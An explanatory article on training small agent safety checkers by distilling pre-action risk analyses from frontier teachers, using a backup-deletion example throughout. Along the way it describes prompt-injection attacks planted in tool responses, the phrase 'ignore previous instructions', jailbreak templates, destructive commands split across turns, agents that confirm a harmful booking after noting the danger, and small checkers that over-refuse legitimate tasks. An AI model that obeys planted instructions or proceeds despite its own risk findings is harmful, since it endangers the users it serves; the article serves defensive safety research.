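# Distilling pre-action risk reasoning from stronger teacher models into smaller agents

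## What a pre-action risk analysis is and how a small model learns to write one

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step it chooses a tool, such as a web browser, a mail program or a command line, and reads what the tool returns before it chooses again. Because the tools act on real files, accounts and machines, a bad step can do damage that a bad chat reply cannot. Before a step takes effect, the agent or a second model can write a pre-action risk analysis, a short text on what the action may cause and whether to take it. Frontier models write better analyses than small models do, so developers use a form of distillation in which a frontier model writes many analyses and a small model is trained on them.

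### The agent loop

Many agents follow the ReAct pattern, in which the model writes a plan in ordinary language and then acts on it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize this loop in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*. A user gives the agent a task $Q$. At step $t$, the agent has a history $H_{t-1}$, which contains the task and every earlier plan, action and observation in order. The agent writes a plan $p_t$ based on the history, then uses both to produce an action $a_t$, which consists of a tool and its arguments. The tool runs and returns an observation $o_t$. The plan, action and observation are added to the history, and the loop repeats until the agent needs no more tools or the surrounding software stops it. The full record is the agent's trajectory.

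Current agents write each action as a structured tool call, with the tool's name and arguments in fixed fields, and separate software executes it. Sun and colleagues place their risk analysis between these two steps, when the action is fully specified but has not yet run. The analysis draws on the visible plan and the tool call, so it does not require access to any hidden reasoning by the agent's model.

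In *MirrorGuard*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) give a reason for intervening after an agent has reasoned but before it acts. They studied computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and observed that a leaning toward a risky act often shows in the written reasoning before any irreversible action. Checking only the user's request would be too early, since the request is often harmless.

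### An example: the old backups

Suppose a user at a small company tells an agent that the server's disk is almost full and asks it to free some space. The agent measures the folders and finds 180 gigabytes in one named `backups_old`. It reasons that the folder is large and old, so deleting it will solve the problem, and it proposes a command to do so. Nobody means harm, and the command would free the space, but it might also destroy the only copy of last year's accounts.

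A useful analysis has to establish what the command would destroy, whether anyone could restore it, and whether the user authorised the deletion. The folder's name is not enough to determine any of this, since "old" may mean that newer copies have replaced these files or only that some time has passed. Some backup systems keep one full copy followed by small files that record later changes, so deleting the old full copy makes the newer files useless. Someone would discover the damage weeks later, when trying to restore a file. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) treats such delayed harm as a separate category. One of its examples is an agent that cleans out logs, which looks like tidying but leaves later audits with nothing to trace. The prompt instructs the model to first predict what will change on the screen right after the action, then judge whether the change could be irreversible,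 whether it could block later steps, and whether it commits the task to a path that is hard to undo.

Whether anyone could restore the folder depends on evidence the agent may not have gathered, such as a listing of off-site storage or a log of the last successful copy. If the history contains no such evidence, a correct analysis records that nobody has checked. Authorisation can also be unclear, since a request to free space permits the agent to delete something but does not plainly cover backups. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such facts may emerge only during execution, because the instruction can leave open which resource the agent will touch and what permission applies to it. For example, a note inside the folder might ask staff to keep everything until a tax audit closes, and the agent would learn of it only by looking.

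For the proposed deletion, a good analysis could run as follows:

> The command permanently removes 180 GB of database backups. The history shows no other copy. The user asked for free space and did not mention backups. Do not delete this folder yet. Check the off-site storage, clear the 40 GB package cache, and ask the user before touching the backups.

The last part is the decision, which for Sun and colleagues is "proceed", "update" or "refuse". "Proceed" lets the action run. "Update" sends the analysis back to the agent, which writes a new plan. This is the right decision for the backups, because the goal is legitimate but the step is not. "Refuse" would fit a user who wanted to delete the backups to hide them from an investigator. Zhang and colleagues have a separate response, "Stop & Ask", for irreversible system operations, and they also require the agent to inspect the evidence first,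 for example by reading a file's metadata.

These middle options matter because deletion is a normal part of maintaining a computer. Zhang and colleagues warn that a safeguard that simply blocks file deletion may seriously impair legitimate maintenance. Under *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agent trajectories, an agent should likewise take a safe way to fulfil the request if one exists, and should not refuse merely because there is some risk.

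### Teacher, student and loss

The frontier model that writes the training text is the teacher, and the smaller model that learns from it is the student. Each training example has two parts. The input $x$ is the agent's state: the task, the history, the plan, the proposed action and the available tools. The target $y$ is the teacher's analysis of that state, ending in a decision. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ so that the target text becomes more probable. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss for one example is

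$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P_\theta\left(y_n \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}\right)$$

Here $y_n$ is the $n$-th token of the teacher's text, $N$ is the number of tokens in it, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns to that token given the input and the teacher's earlier tokens. The term is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the sum of these terms over thousands of examples. After training, the student writes its own analysis of each new state, one token at a time.

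Only the teacher's tokens count toward the loss. Sun and colleagues mask out the input so that the student isn't trained to reproduce the trajectory. If the student is itself the acting agent, the target is a whole trajectory. For this case, in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) sum the loss over the reasoning and action at every step and leave out the observations, which came from the environment.

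Kang and colleagues also describe the more general form of distillation, which compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the finished text. For example, a teacher might put 60 percent on "update" and 35 percent on "refuse", but the text would show only the word it chose. However, companies that sell access to frontier models seldom share the full probabilities, and both Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues train their students on the teacher's text.

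The loss is summed over all the tokens in an analysis, and in an analysis of 200 tokens, the decision may take up one or two. The other terms reward the student for matching the teacher's description, order of points and phrasing. Some of those terms require reading the state correctly, such as the one for the token that indicates whether another copy exists. Many do not, so a student can reduce the loss a long way before its decisions improve much.

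### Why developers distil

The most obvious reason to use a small model is to reduce cost and delay. An agent may take dozens of steps on a task, and each analysis requires another model call. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks for testing agent safety, Chen and colleagues found that their safeguard, running on the large model Qwen3-Max, roughly tripled average latency and raised average token use from about 133,000 to 248,000. Sun and colleagues cite cost and delay as their reason for training a student with 9 billion parameters instead of running the teacher, GPT-5.4, at each step.

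However, a smaller model may save little time. When Chen and colleagues replaced Qwen3-Max with their own 8-billion-parameter student, latency fell by only about 9 percent, probably because the extra call and any replanning by the agent still take time. The cost saving is probably larger, since a small model needs far less hardware per token.

Prompting a small model for risk analyses avoids the need for training, but the model's foresight is weak. Chen and colleagues found that open models without fine-tuning predicted the outcomes of actions poorly and often classed reasonable exploration as high risk. In the backup example, such a model might object when the agent merely lists the folder. Sun and colleagues found a similar problem when an untrained 9-billion-parameter model reviewed agents' actions on legitimate tasks into which an attacker had slipped an instruction. The agents should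 have ignored the instruction and finished the job, but on average across four agents, they refused in more than half of the cases and finished the legitimate task in about a quarter. These results suggest that small models are already cautious enough but lack the ability to tell a dangerous step from one that only resembles it.

On ordinary reasoning tasks, student models can learn a good deal from a teacher. Kang and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter teacher to train tool-using agents of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which rivalled models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters that had learned from written reasoning alone. Their eight benchmarks covered factual questions and mathematics but not harm, and they note that the method does not directly improve a small model's core reasoning.

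### Where the learned reasoning sits

A developer can train the acting agent itself. *Thought Cloning* (2023), an early example, trained an agent to produce a thought before each action by imitating human thinking. The thoughts usually described what the agent was about to do, so software could halt the agent when a dangerous thought appeared. This removed almost all unsafe behaviour in the tests. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) used a GPT-5.2 teacher with a full set of safety rules in its prompt. The student never saw the rules and had to learn caution from the teacher's trajectories.

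This arrangement needs no second model at run time, but it requires access to the agent's parameters, which rules out agents that run on someone else's closed model. The agent may also write an analysis and then fail to act on it. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where a fact about a person made the requested action harmful. In one episode, an agent noted that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the booking. One DeepSeek model, at its default reasoning effort, wrote down the conflict in 81 to 87 percent of its harmful runs and still went ahead. These were general-purpose models, not students of a risk-analysis teacher, but nothing in the SFT loss by itself makes a student act on its analysis.

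The second model can instead be a checker that reviews the agent's proposed action before it runs. The student models Tri-Guard (Sun and colleagues) and SafePred-8B (Chen and colleagues) both work this way. A checker can be used with an agent whose parameters are inaccessible, and the surrounding software can enforce the checker's decision, for example by blocking any deletion the checker rejects. If the checker responds with "update", the agent still has to make good use of the advice. Sun and colleagues allow three attempts per step to revise the plan.

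A third design rewrites the agent's draft thought. In the backup example, the module would receive "this folder is old, so I will delete it" and return "these are backups, so I must confirm that another copy exists before I delete anything". The agent then generates its action from the corrected thought. *Think Twice Before You Act* reports that a small plug-in of this type raised behavioural safety from about 50 percent to around 90 percent on average. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter rewriter on 24,383 examples from a simulated desktop. A larger model judged each thought in the simulation, and a prompted instructor module rewrote the unsafe ones. About 39 percent of the examples were safe thoughts from harmless tasks, which the researchers included to keep the rewriter from learning to refuse everything.

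Rewriting lets the task continue, but the risks the module can detect depend on its input. Yang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter rewriter receives the task, the tool names, the earlier thoughts and observations, and the current thought, but not the action's arguments. If the agent's thought mentioned only "clearing old files", the module would have to infer from the earlier steps that the files were backups.

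Checkers are the best documented of the three. Sun and colleagues, for instance, describe the teacher's prompt, the filter on its answers, the loss and the effect on the agents the checker supervises. Most of the evidence is therefore about small models that judge another model's actions, and it may not hold for an agent that judges its own.

### Judgment and wording

After training, a student may produce an analysis of the backup deletion that nobody could tell from the teacher's. That result fits two quite different accounts of what it learned. A student that has learned the judgment bases its decision on the facts that make the action harmful or harmless. A student that has learned the wording produces the teacher's kind of sentences when it meets the teacher's kind of cues, such as "backup" next to "delete". On the training examples both can reach the same loss. They come apart when the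 situation changes:

| Change to the backup example | Student that learned the judgment | Student that learned the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Someone renames the folder `temp_files`; its contents stay the same | Still holds back the deletion | Lets the deletion run |
| The history shows a tested copy off-site, and the user asks for this folder by name | Lets the deletion run | Still warns of permanent loss |
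| The agent proposes to move the folder to an archive disk that has room for it | Lets the move run | Repeats the warning about deletion |
| The user calls the job "nuking the junk", and nothing else changes | Keeps its decision | Becomes more cautious |

Yang and colleagues state the general requirement that an agent should behave the same when only the apparent risk changes, and change its behaviour when the evidence changes what is permitted. *AURA-Eval* applies a related idea by pairing scenarios that share a domain, structure and goal but differ in whether the task can be done safely. A student model may meet the requirement only in part. It might respond correctly to a missing authorisation but still treat every deletion as permanent, so a tester has to vary one fact at a time and check whether the decision changes.

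## How the teacher's analyses are produced

A developer produces the training text by collecting states in which an agent is about to act, writing a prompt that specifies what the teacher must examine and which fields it must fill in, and then running the teacher on every state. Tri-Guard and SafePred both follow this order, but their analyses look quite different because the two groups collected states and wrote prompts with different dangers in mind.

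### Tri-Guard: from benchmark problems to agent states

Agents rarely do serious harm in ordinary use, so logs of real work contain few steps that deserve a warning. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *StepGuard* that writing such cases by hand is expensive and hard to extend across tools and risks. Developers therefore have models generate most of the material.

Sun and colleagues started from four existing safety benchmarks. From InjecAgent they took harmless tasks, simulated tools and templates for prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in the agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. From AgentAlign they took harmful and harmless agent tasks. JailbreakBench and HarmBench contain harmful requests meant for chatbots, so GPT-5.4 rewrote these as tasks that an agent could carry out with tools. GPT-5.4 also merged short tasks from the same environment,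 such as a mail account, into longer ones with several steps, because a longer task has more places where planted text can enter. This produced 5,288 tasks, some with the planted instruction in the user's request and others with it in a tool's response.

The researchers then ran agents on these tasks, choosing models that would sometimes go wrong. For the injection tasks they used GPT-4o, which follows some planted instructions but not others. For the harmful requests they used Grok-4.2-Fast and an "uncensored" variant of Qwen3.5, both of which are more likely to comply.

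Each trajectory received a reference decision based on the type of task and the tools the agent had called. If the agent had followed a planted instruction, the decision was "update", because the user's own goal was still legitimate. The decision was "refuse" for harmful requests, and "proceed" for harmless tasks and for injection tasks in which the agent had ignored the planted instruction.

These rules have no category for honest mistakes. In the backup example from the previous section, the user means well and there is no attacker, so the trajectory would count as harmless and the deletion would be labeled "proceed". Every "update" in the data involves planted text. A student can learn from Tri-Guard's data to notice planted instructions, but the reference decisions do little to teach it to check whether a second copy of a folder exists.

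### Tri-Guard's prompt and fields

The teacher, GPT-5.4, used the same system prompt that the student would later use. The prompt required it to look for planted instructions, departures from what the user wanted, inherently dangerous tasks, and dangerous tools.

The prompt also breaks the decision into a series of checks. If the user's task is dangerous, the teacher explains why and chooses "refuse". If the task is acceptable but the action is harmful, the teacher looks for a safe way to finish the task. If it finds one, it suggests that alternative and chooses "update"; otherwise it chooses "refuse". If the action is harmless and helps with the task, it chooses "proceed".

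The teacher writes its analysis in five fields, each limited to one or two sentences, and puts the decision at the end. For the proposed deletion of `backups_old`, it might write:

> User Intent: The user wants to free space on a server whose disk is almost full.
>
> Agent Reasoning: The agent concludes from the folder's name and size that nobody needs it. Nothing in the history supports that conclusion.
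>
> Current Action: The command permanently deletes 180 GB of database backups, and the history shows no other copy.
>
> Alignment Check: The deletion would free space, but the user did not mention backups. Clearing the 40 GB package cache would help without this risk.
>
> Security Check: No tool response contains an injected instruction.
>
> Decision: Update Action

The format has room for the right analysis but does little to elicit it. No field covers whether anyone could undo the action, which is the most important fact here, so the teacher has to include it unprompted in the two sentences on the current action. The security field covers injected instructions, and this case has none.

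The same fields work well for the attacks Sun and colleagues had in mind. In one of their tests, a user asked the agent to review a merger's legal implications, and a tool's response contained an order to open another client's records. The trained Tri-Guard model identified the planted instruction under both "Agent Reasoning" and "Security Check", classed the records as unrelated to the merger, and directed the agent back to its legal and compliance tools.

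### SafePred: predicted consequences and written policies

Chen and colleagues took their states from OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks that they also used to test the trained student. They collected 1,575 examples using three teachers, Gemini-2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, and used 1,417 for training and 158 for validation. The student therefore has to fit a mixture of three writing styles and possibly three different thresholds for calling an action risky.

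For each example, the teacher receives the screen as an accessibility tree (a text listing of the windows, buttons and fields, of the kind screen readers use), along with the task, the recent steps, the proposed action and a set of safety policies. A language model extracts these policies from existing documents, in this case the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and merges those that overlap. Each policy has an identifier, a scope, a description and a risk level. The researchers add a general policy, P000, under which every action should be a meaningful step toward the user's goal.

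After predicting the action's immediate and later effects, the teacher checks these predictions against the policies. Under the prompt's rules, hostile text on the screen counts as a violation only if the agent acts on it. This should discourage the teacher from flagging a harmless step just because something suspicious is visible. If the teacher finds a violation, it explains which policy the action breaks, what will happen if the action goes ahead, and what the agent could do instead.

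The output begins with a short passage of reasoning, followed by fields in JSON, a text format that software can read. With some minor fields left out, the backup deletion could produce:

> Reasoning: The command will remove the folder at once. The agent has not looked for another copy, so it is guessing that the backups are redundant.
>
> State change: `backups_old` will disappear and free disk space will rise by 180 GB.
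>
> Long-term impact: The disk problem will be solved for now. If no other copy exists, the company will be unable to restore its older data, and nobody may notice until they need it.
>
> Risk explanation: The agent makes an unsupported assumption about data that it cannot bring back.
>
> Violated policies: P003
>
> Guidance: Do not delete the folder. Check the off-site storage for a tested copy, clear the package cache, and ask the user about the backups.
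>
> Risk score: 0.8

This format suits the example better because it has a separate field for the delayed loss. But the prediction only leads to a warning if a policy covers it. Deleting the folder serves the user's goal, so P000 would probably not apply. P003 forbids arbitrary decisions, and Chen and colleagues cite it in a case where an agent was about to guess an administrator's password. It also fits the backup example, because the agent is guessing there too. Without such a policy, a teacher could predict the loss correctly and still report no violation. Chen and colleagues found that vague policies limit what their system can detect.

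The policies also broaden what counts as a risk. In another published case, an agent kept clicking the same bookmark button without getting anywhere. This broke P000 and scored 0.8 for risk, the same as an agent that was about to email material to an attacker. In all four worked cases, the flagged action scored 0.8 and the corrected one scored 0.0, with the threshold for intervention at 0.7. If the training examples look like this, the student can learn little from the scores about how much more dangerous one risky action is than another.

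SafePred either passes an action or returns it to the agent with guidance, which is similar to Tri-Guard's "update". It has no separate "refuse" option. This reflects Chen and colleagues' focus on agents that are not malicious but can make mistakes or fall for an attack.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the predictions were useful by removing them one at a time from the full system, which runs on a large model. On 44 tasks with long-term risks, task success was 18 percent without the short-term prediction and 23 percent without the long-term one. They compare these figures with 35 percent for the complete system, but that is its score on all 100 OS-Harm tasks, and no whole number of successes out of 44 gives 35 percent. The true gap on the long-term tasks is therefore probably smaller than the published one.

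### Whether the teacher sees the correct decision

Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write its analyses without giving it the reference decision, then discarded any analysis whose decision did not match the reference. The alternative is answer-conditioned generation, in which the teacher is given the correct decision first and then writes reasoning to support it.

Zheng and colleagues chose this alternative for StepGuard, a checker with 4 billion parameters. Their software writes a task with a risk at a chosen step and runs it until the agent takes the unsafe action. It then returns to the point just before that action and generates two safe continuations, one in which the agent declines the risky step and one in which it notices the risk and finds a safe way to continue. A separate harmless task uses the same tools, so that a student cannot treat a particular tool as a sign of danger. In the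 backup example, this method would produce one history with three endings: the agent deletes the folder, declines to touch it, or checks for another copy and clears the cache instead.

Because the software planted the risk, the safety of each action and the type of risk are already known. GPT-5.4 receives both facts and writes the target response from them, and the researchers discard any response that contradicts either one. Giving the teacher these facts means the dataset can keep hard cases that the teacher would get wrong on its own. The researchers trained the student on about 3,000 of these examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

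Experiments in mathematics give a reason for caution about showing the teacher the correct answer. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, solve problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem. The other also contained the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. The researchers kept solutions with the right final answer, matched the two sets on 935 problems, and trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

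On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, the copy trained on answer-blind solutions scored 95.1 percent, practically the same as the model's 95.2 before this training. The copy trained on answer-conditioned solutions scored 78.9, 16.2 points lower than the answer-blind copy. It lost nothing on the easiest problems, but the gap reached 27.2 points on olympiad problems. Because the model learned from its own solutions, the experiment measures the damage from answer-conditioning, not the benefit of a stronger teacher. A Qwen3-8B student had similar losses, of 10.2 and 14.8 points, when it learned from answer-conditioned solutions written by two teachers from other model families.

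Answer-conditioned solutions were shorter, but length did not explain the loss. When Lee and colleagues cut the answer-blind solutions to match, the student still scored 95.0. A better explanation is that the model was justifying an answer it already had. The answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47 percent of the answer-conditioned solutions, compared with 27 percent of the answer-blind ones. A student trained only on solutions with such an early answer scored 64.2. When the researchers deleted only the line where the answer first appeared, a student trained on the same solutions scored 88.8.

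The instruction to argue toward the answer caused most of the loss in the student's score. When the prompt showed the answer but told the teacher to derive the solution first and give the answer only at the end, the student scored 90.7, recovering more than two-thirds of the loss. Under two other instructions that were more neutral, with the answer still visible, the loss was only about one point.

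Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that a model also expresses less doubt when it is shown a full worked solution. They counted ten words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" in solutions by a model with 7 billion parameters. These words appeared an average of 182.5 times per solution when the model worked unaided, and 8.8 times when it could see the worked solution. The guided solutions were only about a seventh as long, but the rate per token still fell by about two-thirds. Training the model on 800 correct guided solutions lowered its MATH-500 score from 92.2 to 65.5, while training it on 800 correct unguided ones lowered the score only to 90.9.

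### What this means for risk analyses

The same problem could arise with agents. Suppose a teacher sees the label "update" next to the backup deletion. It could easily justify the label by writing that the folder holds the only copy. If the label were "proceed", it could just as easily write that newer copies have replaced these files. The history supports neither statement. A student trained on such text would learn to assert whichever fact fits the decision, and at run time it would have no label to start from. Filtering would not help, because the decision is correct in every example.

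Labelling errors make this worse. As noted above, Tri-Guard's labelling rules would give the backup deletion a "proceed". A teacher that hasn't seen the label may well choose "update", and the filter would then discard a good example. An answer-conditioned teacher would do more harm, because it would probably write a justification for deleting the backups, which would go into the training data.

The effect may also be smaller here than in mathematics. A Tri-Guard analysis has at most eight sentences and leads to one of three decisions, while a solution to a hard math problem can run to thousands of tokens. Lee and colleagues found no significant loss from answer-conditioning on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, and they argue that it does harm only where a model has to derive its answer.

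This result is less reassuring than it seems, because the students who took the multiple-choice tests had all learned from solutions to mathematics problems. The damage did not spread to multiple-choice questions, but the result does not cover students that learn from answer-conditioned explanations of a choice among options, which would be a closer parallel to a risk decision.

Some risk decisions need more reasoning than others. A planted "ignore previous instructions" is easy to recognise, and a teacher would probably describe it in much the same way whether or not it knew the label. To judge the backup deletion, the model has to search the history for another copy and work out the consequences if there is none. Answer-conditioning is more likely to do harm in cases like this, because a teacher that knows the label can skip the search.

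After supervised fine-tuning, StepGuard was much less accurate on safe actions than on unsafe ones, as one might expect if its teacher had learned to argue for danger. But the mix of examples in its training data could have had the same effect. A fair test would need a second student, trained on analyses of the same states that the teacher wrote without seeing the answers. The wording of the teacher's instructions would matter too, given how much it changed the results in mathematics.

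The safer default is to withhold the label from the teacher, even on cases it has failed without it. Lee and colleagues tried showing the answer only on mathematics problems the teacher had failed. Solutions written with the answer shown made up 46 percent of the training set, and the student scored 4.0 points lower than one trained only on solutions written without it. If withholding the label leaves too few hard cases, a derive-first prompt could require the teacher to list what the action changes, what the history establishes and what nobody has checked, and only then decide.

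### Prompt wording, length and templates

Even when the teacher has not seen the label, small changes to its instructions can greatly affect the student. The most systematic evidence comes from chat safety, where a model must refuse harmful requests but does not use tools. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025; a different group from MirrorGuard's) compared six kinds of training text on four students with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

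The researchers combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, which are framings meant to get around a model's refusals, such as a role-playing story. DeepSeek-R1 answered these prompts under its default settings and under two revised prompts. The first revision, taken from the earlier RealSafe project, included a reminder to watch for illegal or unethical requests. The second included an instruction to refuse such requests at once, without looking for other ways to fulfil them. GPT-4o wrote two shorter versions, one with brief free-form reasoning and one that went through a fixed list of eight harm categories. The last version had only a standard refusal, with no reasoning. Each training set contained 1,000 responses that had passed a safety classifier and 100 answers to harmless questions.

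The table averages the results over the four students. Attack success is the share of harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, that led to an unsafe response. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the student declined.

| Training text | Length relative to default | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (student before training) | – | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, default | 100% | 40.8% | 1.9% |
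| DeepSeek-R1, RealSafe prompt | 77% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, immediate refusal | 70% | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o, short reasoning | 27% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o, fixed categories | 31% | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| Refusal without reasoning | 3% | 31.5% | 4.8% |

The default responses had already passed the safety classifier, yet they helped the students least of all the versions with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attributed much of this to what they call weak vacillation. The teacher's response firmly rejects the harmful core of a request, such as instructions for a bomb, but then wavers over whether to keep the detective persona the user wanted. The classifier does not flag this as harmful. On the 7-billion-parameter student, removing every other risky pattern did not reduce attack success, but removing weak vacillation as well reduced it from 45 to 21 percent. Cleaning the data this way would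 have left only 6.6 percent of the responses, so changing the prompt was much more efficient.

Short reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues compared the texts, they found the same basic steps in each: analyse the request, check it against policy, and settle on a response. The longer texts added speculation, such as that the user might only be curious, which rarely changed the outcome. Some reasoning was still necessary. The bare refusals left one student exactly as vulnerable as before and sharply reduced two others' scores on mathematics and coding tests.

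The choice of teacher also affected the results, though the revised prompts helped with every teacher tested. When the smallest student was trained on short reasoning from Claude-3.5-Sonnet, attacks succeeded 14.7 percent of the time, compared with 7.3 percent for GPT-4o, but the student made fewer unnecessary refusals. Leaving out the 100 harmless examples had an even larger effect on unnecessary refusals, raising the rate to as much as 54.7 percent.

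Some of these lessons should carry over to agents. It is easier to shape the teacher's text through the prompt than by filtering, and the training data need to include harmless cases. But the immediate-refusal prompt is a poor model for agents because it forbids the teacher to consider other ways to fulfil a request, and an "update" depends on finding one. In the backups example, a student trained this way could refuse to free any disk space at all.

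The result on length is also less certain for agents. A chat model can usually recognise a harmful request from the request itself, while the danger of a tool call may depend on something the agent read twenty steps earlier. Sun and colleagues tested an untrained Qwen3.5-9B as the checker on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless agent tasks, with its built-in reasoning mode on and off. Turning reasoning on raised refusals of harmful tasks from 97.7 to 98.3 percent, but it also raised refusals of harmless tasks from 36.9 to 42.6 percent. The extra thinking mostly made the model more cautious. Sun and colleagues therefore turned the reasoning mode off for Tri-Guard and limited its output to 512 tokens. This comparison does not test whether a trained checker would make better use of a longer analysis.

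### The teacher's reasoning and the account it writes

With reasoning mode off, the five fields contain the only reasoning Tri-Guard writes before it decides. It therefore matters whether the teacher's text contains the steps that led to the decision or was written afterwards to fit the form.

DeepSeek-R1 outputs its reasoning, so the chat-safety study used that reasoning as its default training text. GPT-4o wrote the short and template versions on request, and students trained on them were much safer. The two sets of text also came from different teachers and prompts, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the type of text. It still shows that a model's raw reasoning is not automatically better training material, since it can include hesitations that the student would be better off without.

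Tri-Guard's teacher, GPT-5.4, also writes its analyses on request. If it reasoned privately before answering, it may have chosen "update" before writing the first field. This resembles answer-conditioned generation, where a label gives the teacher information that the student will never have. But private reasoning uses only the tools, the history and the proposed action. The student can see these too, so it could in principle reach the same decision for the same reasons.

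The teacher's written analysis may leave out the steps a small model most needs to learn. Suppose an agent proposes to delete backups, and the teacher privately checks forty earlier observations, finds no sign of another copy, and writes "the history shows no other copy". The student is trained on the conclusion without the search that led to it, so it can learn to write that sentence whenever an agent proposes to delete backups, even when observation 31 lists a tested off-site copy.

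A prompt can reduce this risk by requiring the teacher to cite its evidence. In the SafePred case with the bookmark button, the analysis refers to steps 12 to 15, where the agent had already performed the same actions. Anyone with the trajectory can check this, and a student that learns to write such references has to get the step numbers from the history in its input. Tri-Guard's prompt doesn't require evidence, but its fields could, for example by having the teacher name the observation that shows another copy or list the places where the agent has not yet looked.

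## How the analyses are filtered and resampled

Even a strong teacher writes some bad analyses. It may overlook a planted instruction, invent a fact about the backups, or give a good reason and then make the wrong decision. Developers therefore test the analyses before training and discard those that fail. Most of these tests check only the decision, because software can easily compare one word with a label. A person or another model has to read the reasoning to test it.

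### Matching the decision to a label

A decision-match filter, such as the one in Tri-Guard's pipeline, keeps an analysis only if its final decision matches a reference label. Sun and colleagues can derive their labels from the agent's tool calls because they know what each planted instruction asks for. A call to the corresponding tool shows that the agent obeyed the instruction, so the label is "update".

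The filter removes analyses in which the teacher missed an injection and wrote "proceed". It also removes those in which the teacher wrote "refuse" although the user's own goal was legitimate, which is useful because untrained small models already refuse too much. However, an analysis passes if the teacher writes "update" because it considers the email tool risky and never mentions the planted instruction. Comparing decisions can only show that the decisions are correct, although Sun and colleagues write that the filter also ensures high-quality feedback. In describing the pipeline, they don't report how many analyses they discarded or mention checking the reasoning in the ones they kept.

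The label also covers a whole trajectory, but each analysis covers only one step. If an agent reads a mailbox at step 1 and obeys a planted instruction at step 3, "proceed" is right for the first step and "update" for the third. A developer who wants analyses of both steps needs a separate label for each, because otherwise the filter will discard a correct analysis of the first.

A high pass rate is weak evidence of sound reasoning. *Project Aletheia* (2026) used a solver to check a teacher's solutions to logic problems, and 496 of 500 passed. The solver checked only the final assignment of values, and the paper notes that the steps before it may be hallucinated. The answer-conditioned solutions that did so much damage in the mathematics experiments had also all passed a correctness filter. Lee and colleagues point out that such a filter cannot detect how a solution was produced.

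The filter helps more when fewer unsound analyses reach the right decision by luck. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 analyses, 800 sound and 200 unsound, and all the sound ones match their labels. If half of the unsound ones also match, the filter keeps 900 analyses, 100 of them unsound, which reduces the unsound share from 20 percent to 11 percent.

Now suppose nearly every label is "proceed", as in logs of ordinary work. A teacher that hardly reads the state will usually write "proceed" too, so perhaps 90 percent of the unsound analyses match the label. The filter then keeps 980 analyses, of which 180 (18 percent) are unsound. Most of these approve a harmless action that the teacher never properly checked, and a student trained on them learns to write that an action is safe without checking it.

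In general, if a share $s$ of the sound analyses and a share $q$ of the unsound ones match their labels, then

$$\frac{\text{unsound analyses kept}}{\text{sound analyses kept}} = \frac{200}{800} \times \frac{q}{s}$$

The filter cleans the data only if $q$ is smaller than $s$. If labelling errors reduce $s$ to 0.9 while $q$ is also 0.9, the filter discards a tenth of the data and leaves the rest no cleaner. Balancing the labels lowers $q$. With equal numbers of "proceed", "update" and "refuse", a random guess matches the label one time in three, so the filter would leave about 67 unsound analyses in 867, or 8 percent.

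### Drawing several analyses for each state

A filter removes the most examples from the hardest states, because that is where the teacher most often fails. Developers can compensate with rejection sampling, in which the teacher writes several analyses of the same state and the developer keeps those that pass. If each analysis passes with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ passes is

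$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a teacher is right about a state one time in five, the probability that at least one of eight attempts passes and the state enters the training data is 0.83. With a single attempt, it would be 0.2.

Resampling can increase the share of unsound analyses in the data. If a teacher gets a state wrong four times out of five, its reasoning about that state is probably unreliable, so an analysis that passes may be a lucky guess. Suppose the teacher always analyses 900 of 1,000 states soundly. On the other 100, the hard states, it reaches the right decision one time in five, and three-quarters of these successes are luck. With one attempt per state, 20 analyses of hard states enter the data, and 15 of them are unsound, or 1.6 percent of the 920 analyses kept. With eight attempts and one passing analysis kept per state, about 83 analyses of hard states enter, and 62 are unsound,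 or 6.3 percent of the total.

The number of sound analyses of hard states also rises, from 5 to about 21, so resampling may still be worthwhile. But three in four analyses of hard states are still unsound, and the student needs the teacher's help most in those states. A stricter rule could require at least four of the eight attempts to pass. A state with a one-in-five pass rate would then be kept only about 6 percent of the time, so the rule would remove most of the hard cases along with the lucky guesses. It seems better to record each state's pass rate and have someone read the analyses from states where only one or two attempts passed.

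### The distributed-risk pipeline

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, combined resampling with a check on the stated reason. They studied attacks that a user spreads over several turns. For example, the user asks for a function that returns the first half of a destructive command, then one that returns the second half, and finally tells the agent to run the two together. The training target is a safe response to the last request, consisting of reasoning and a call to a FINISH action, which ends the task with a refusal message.

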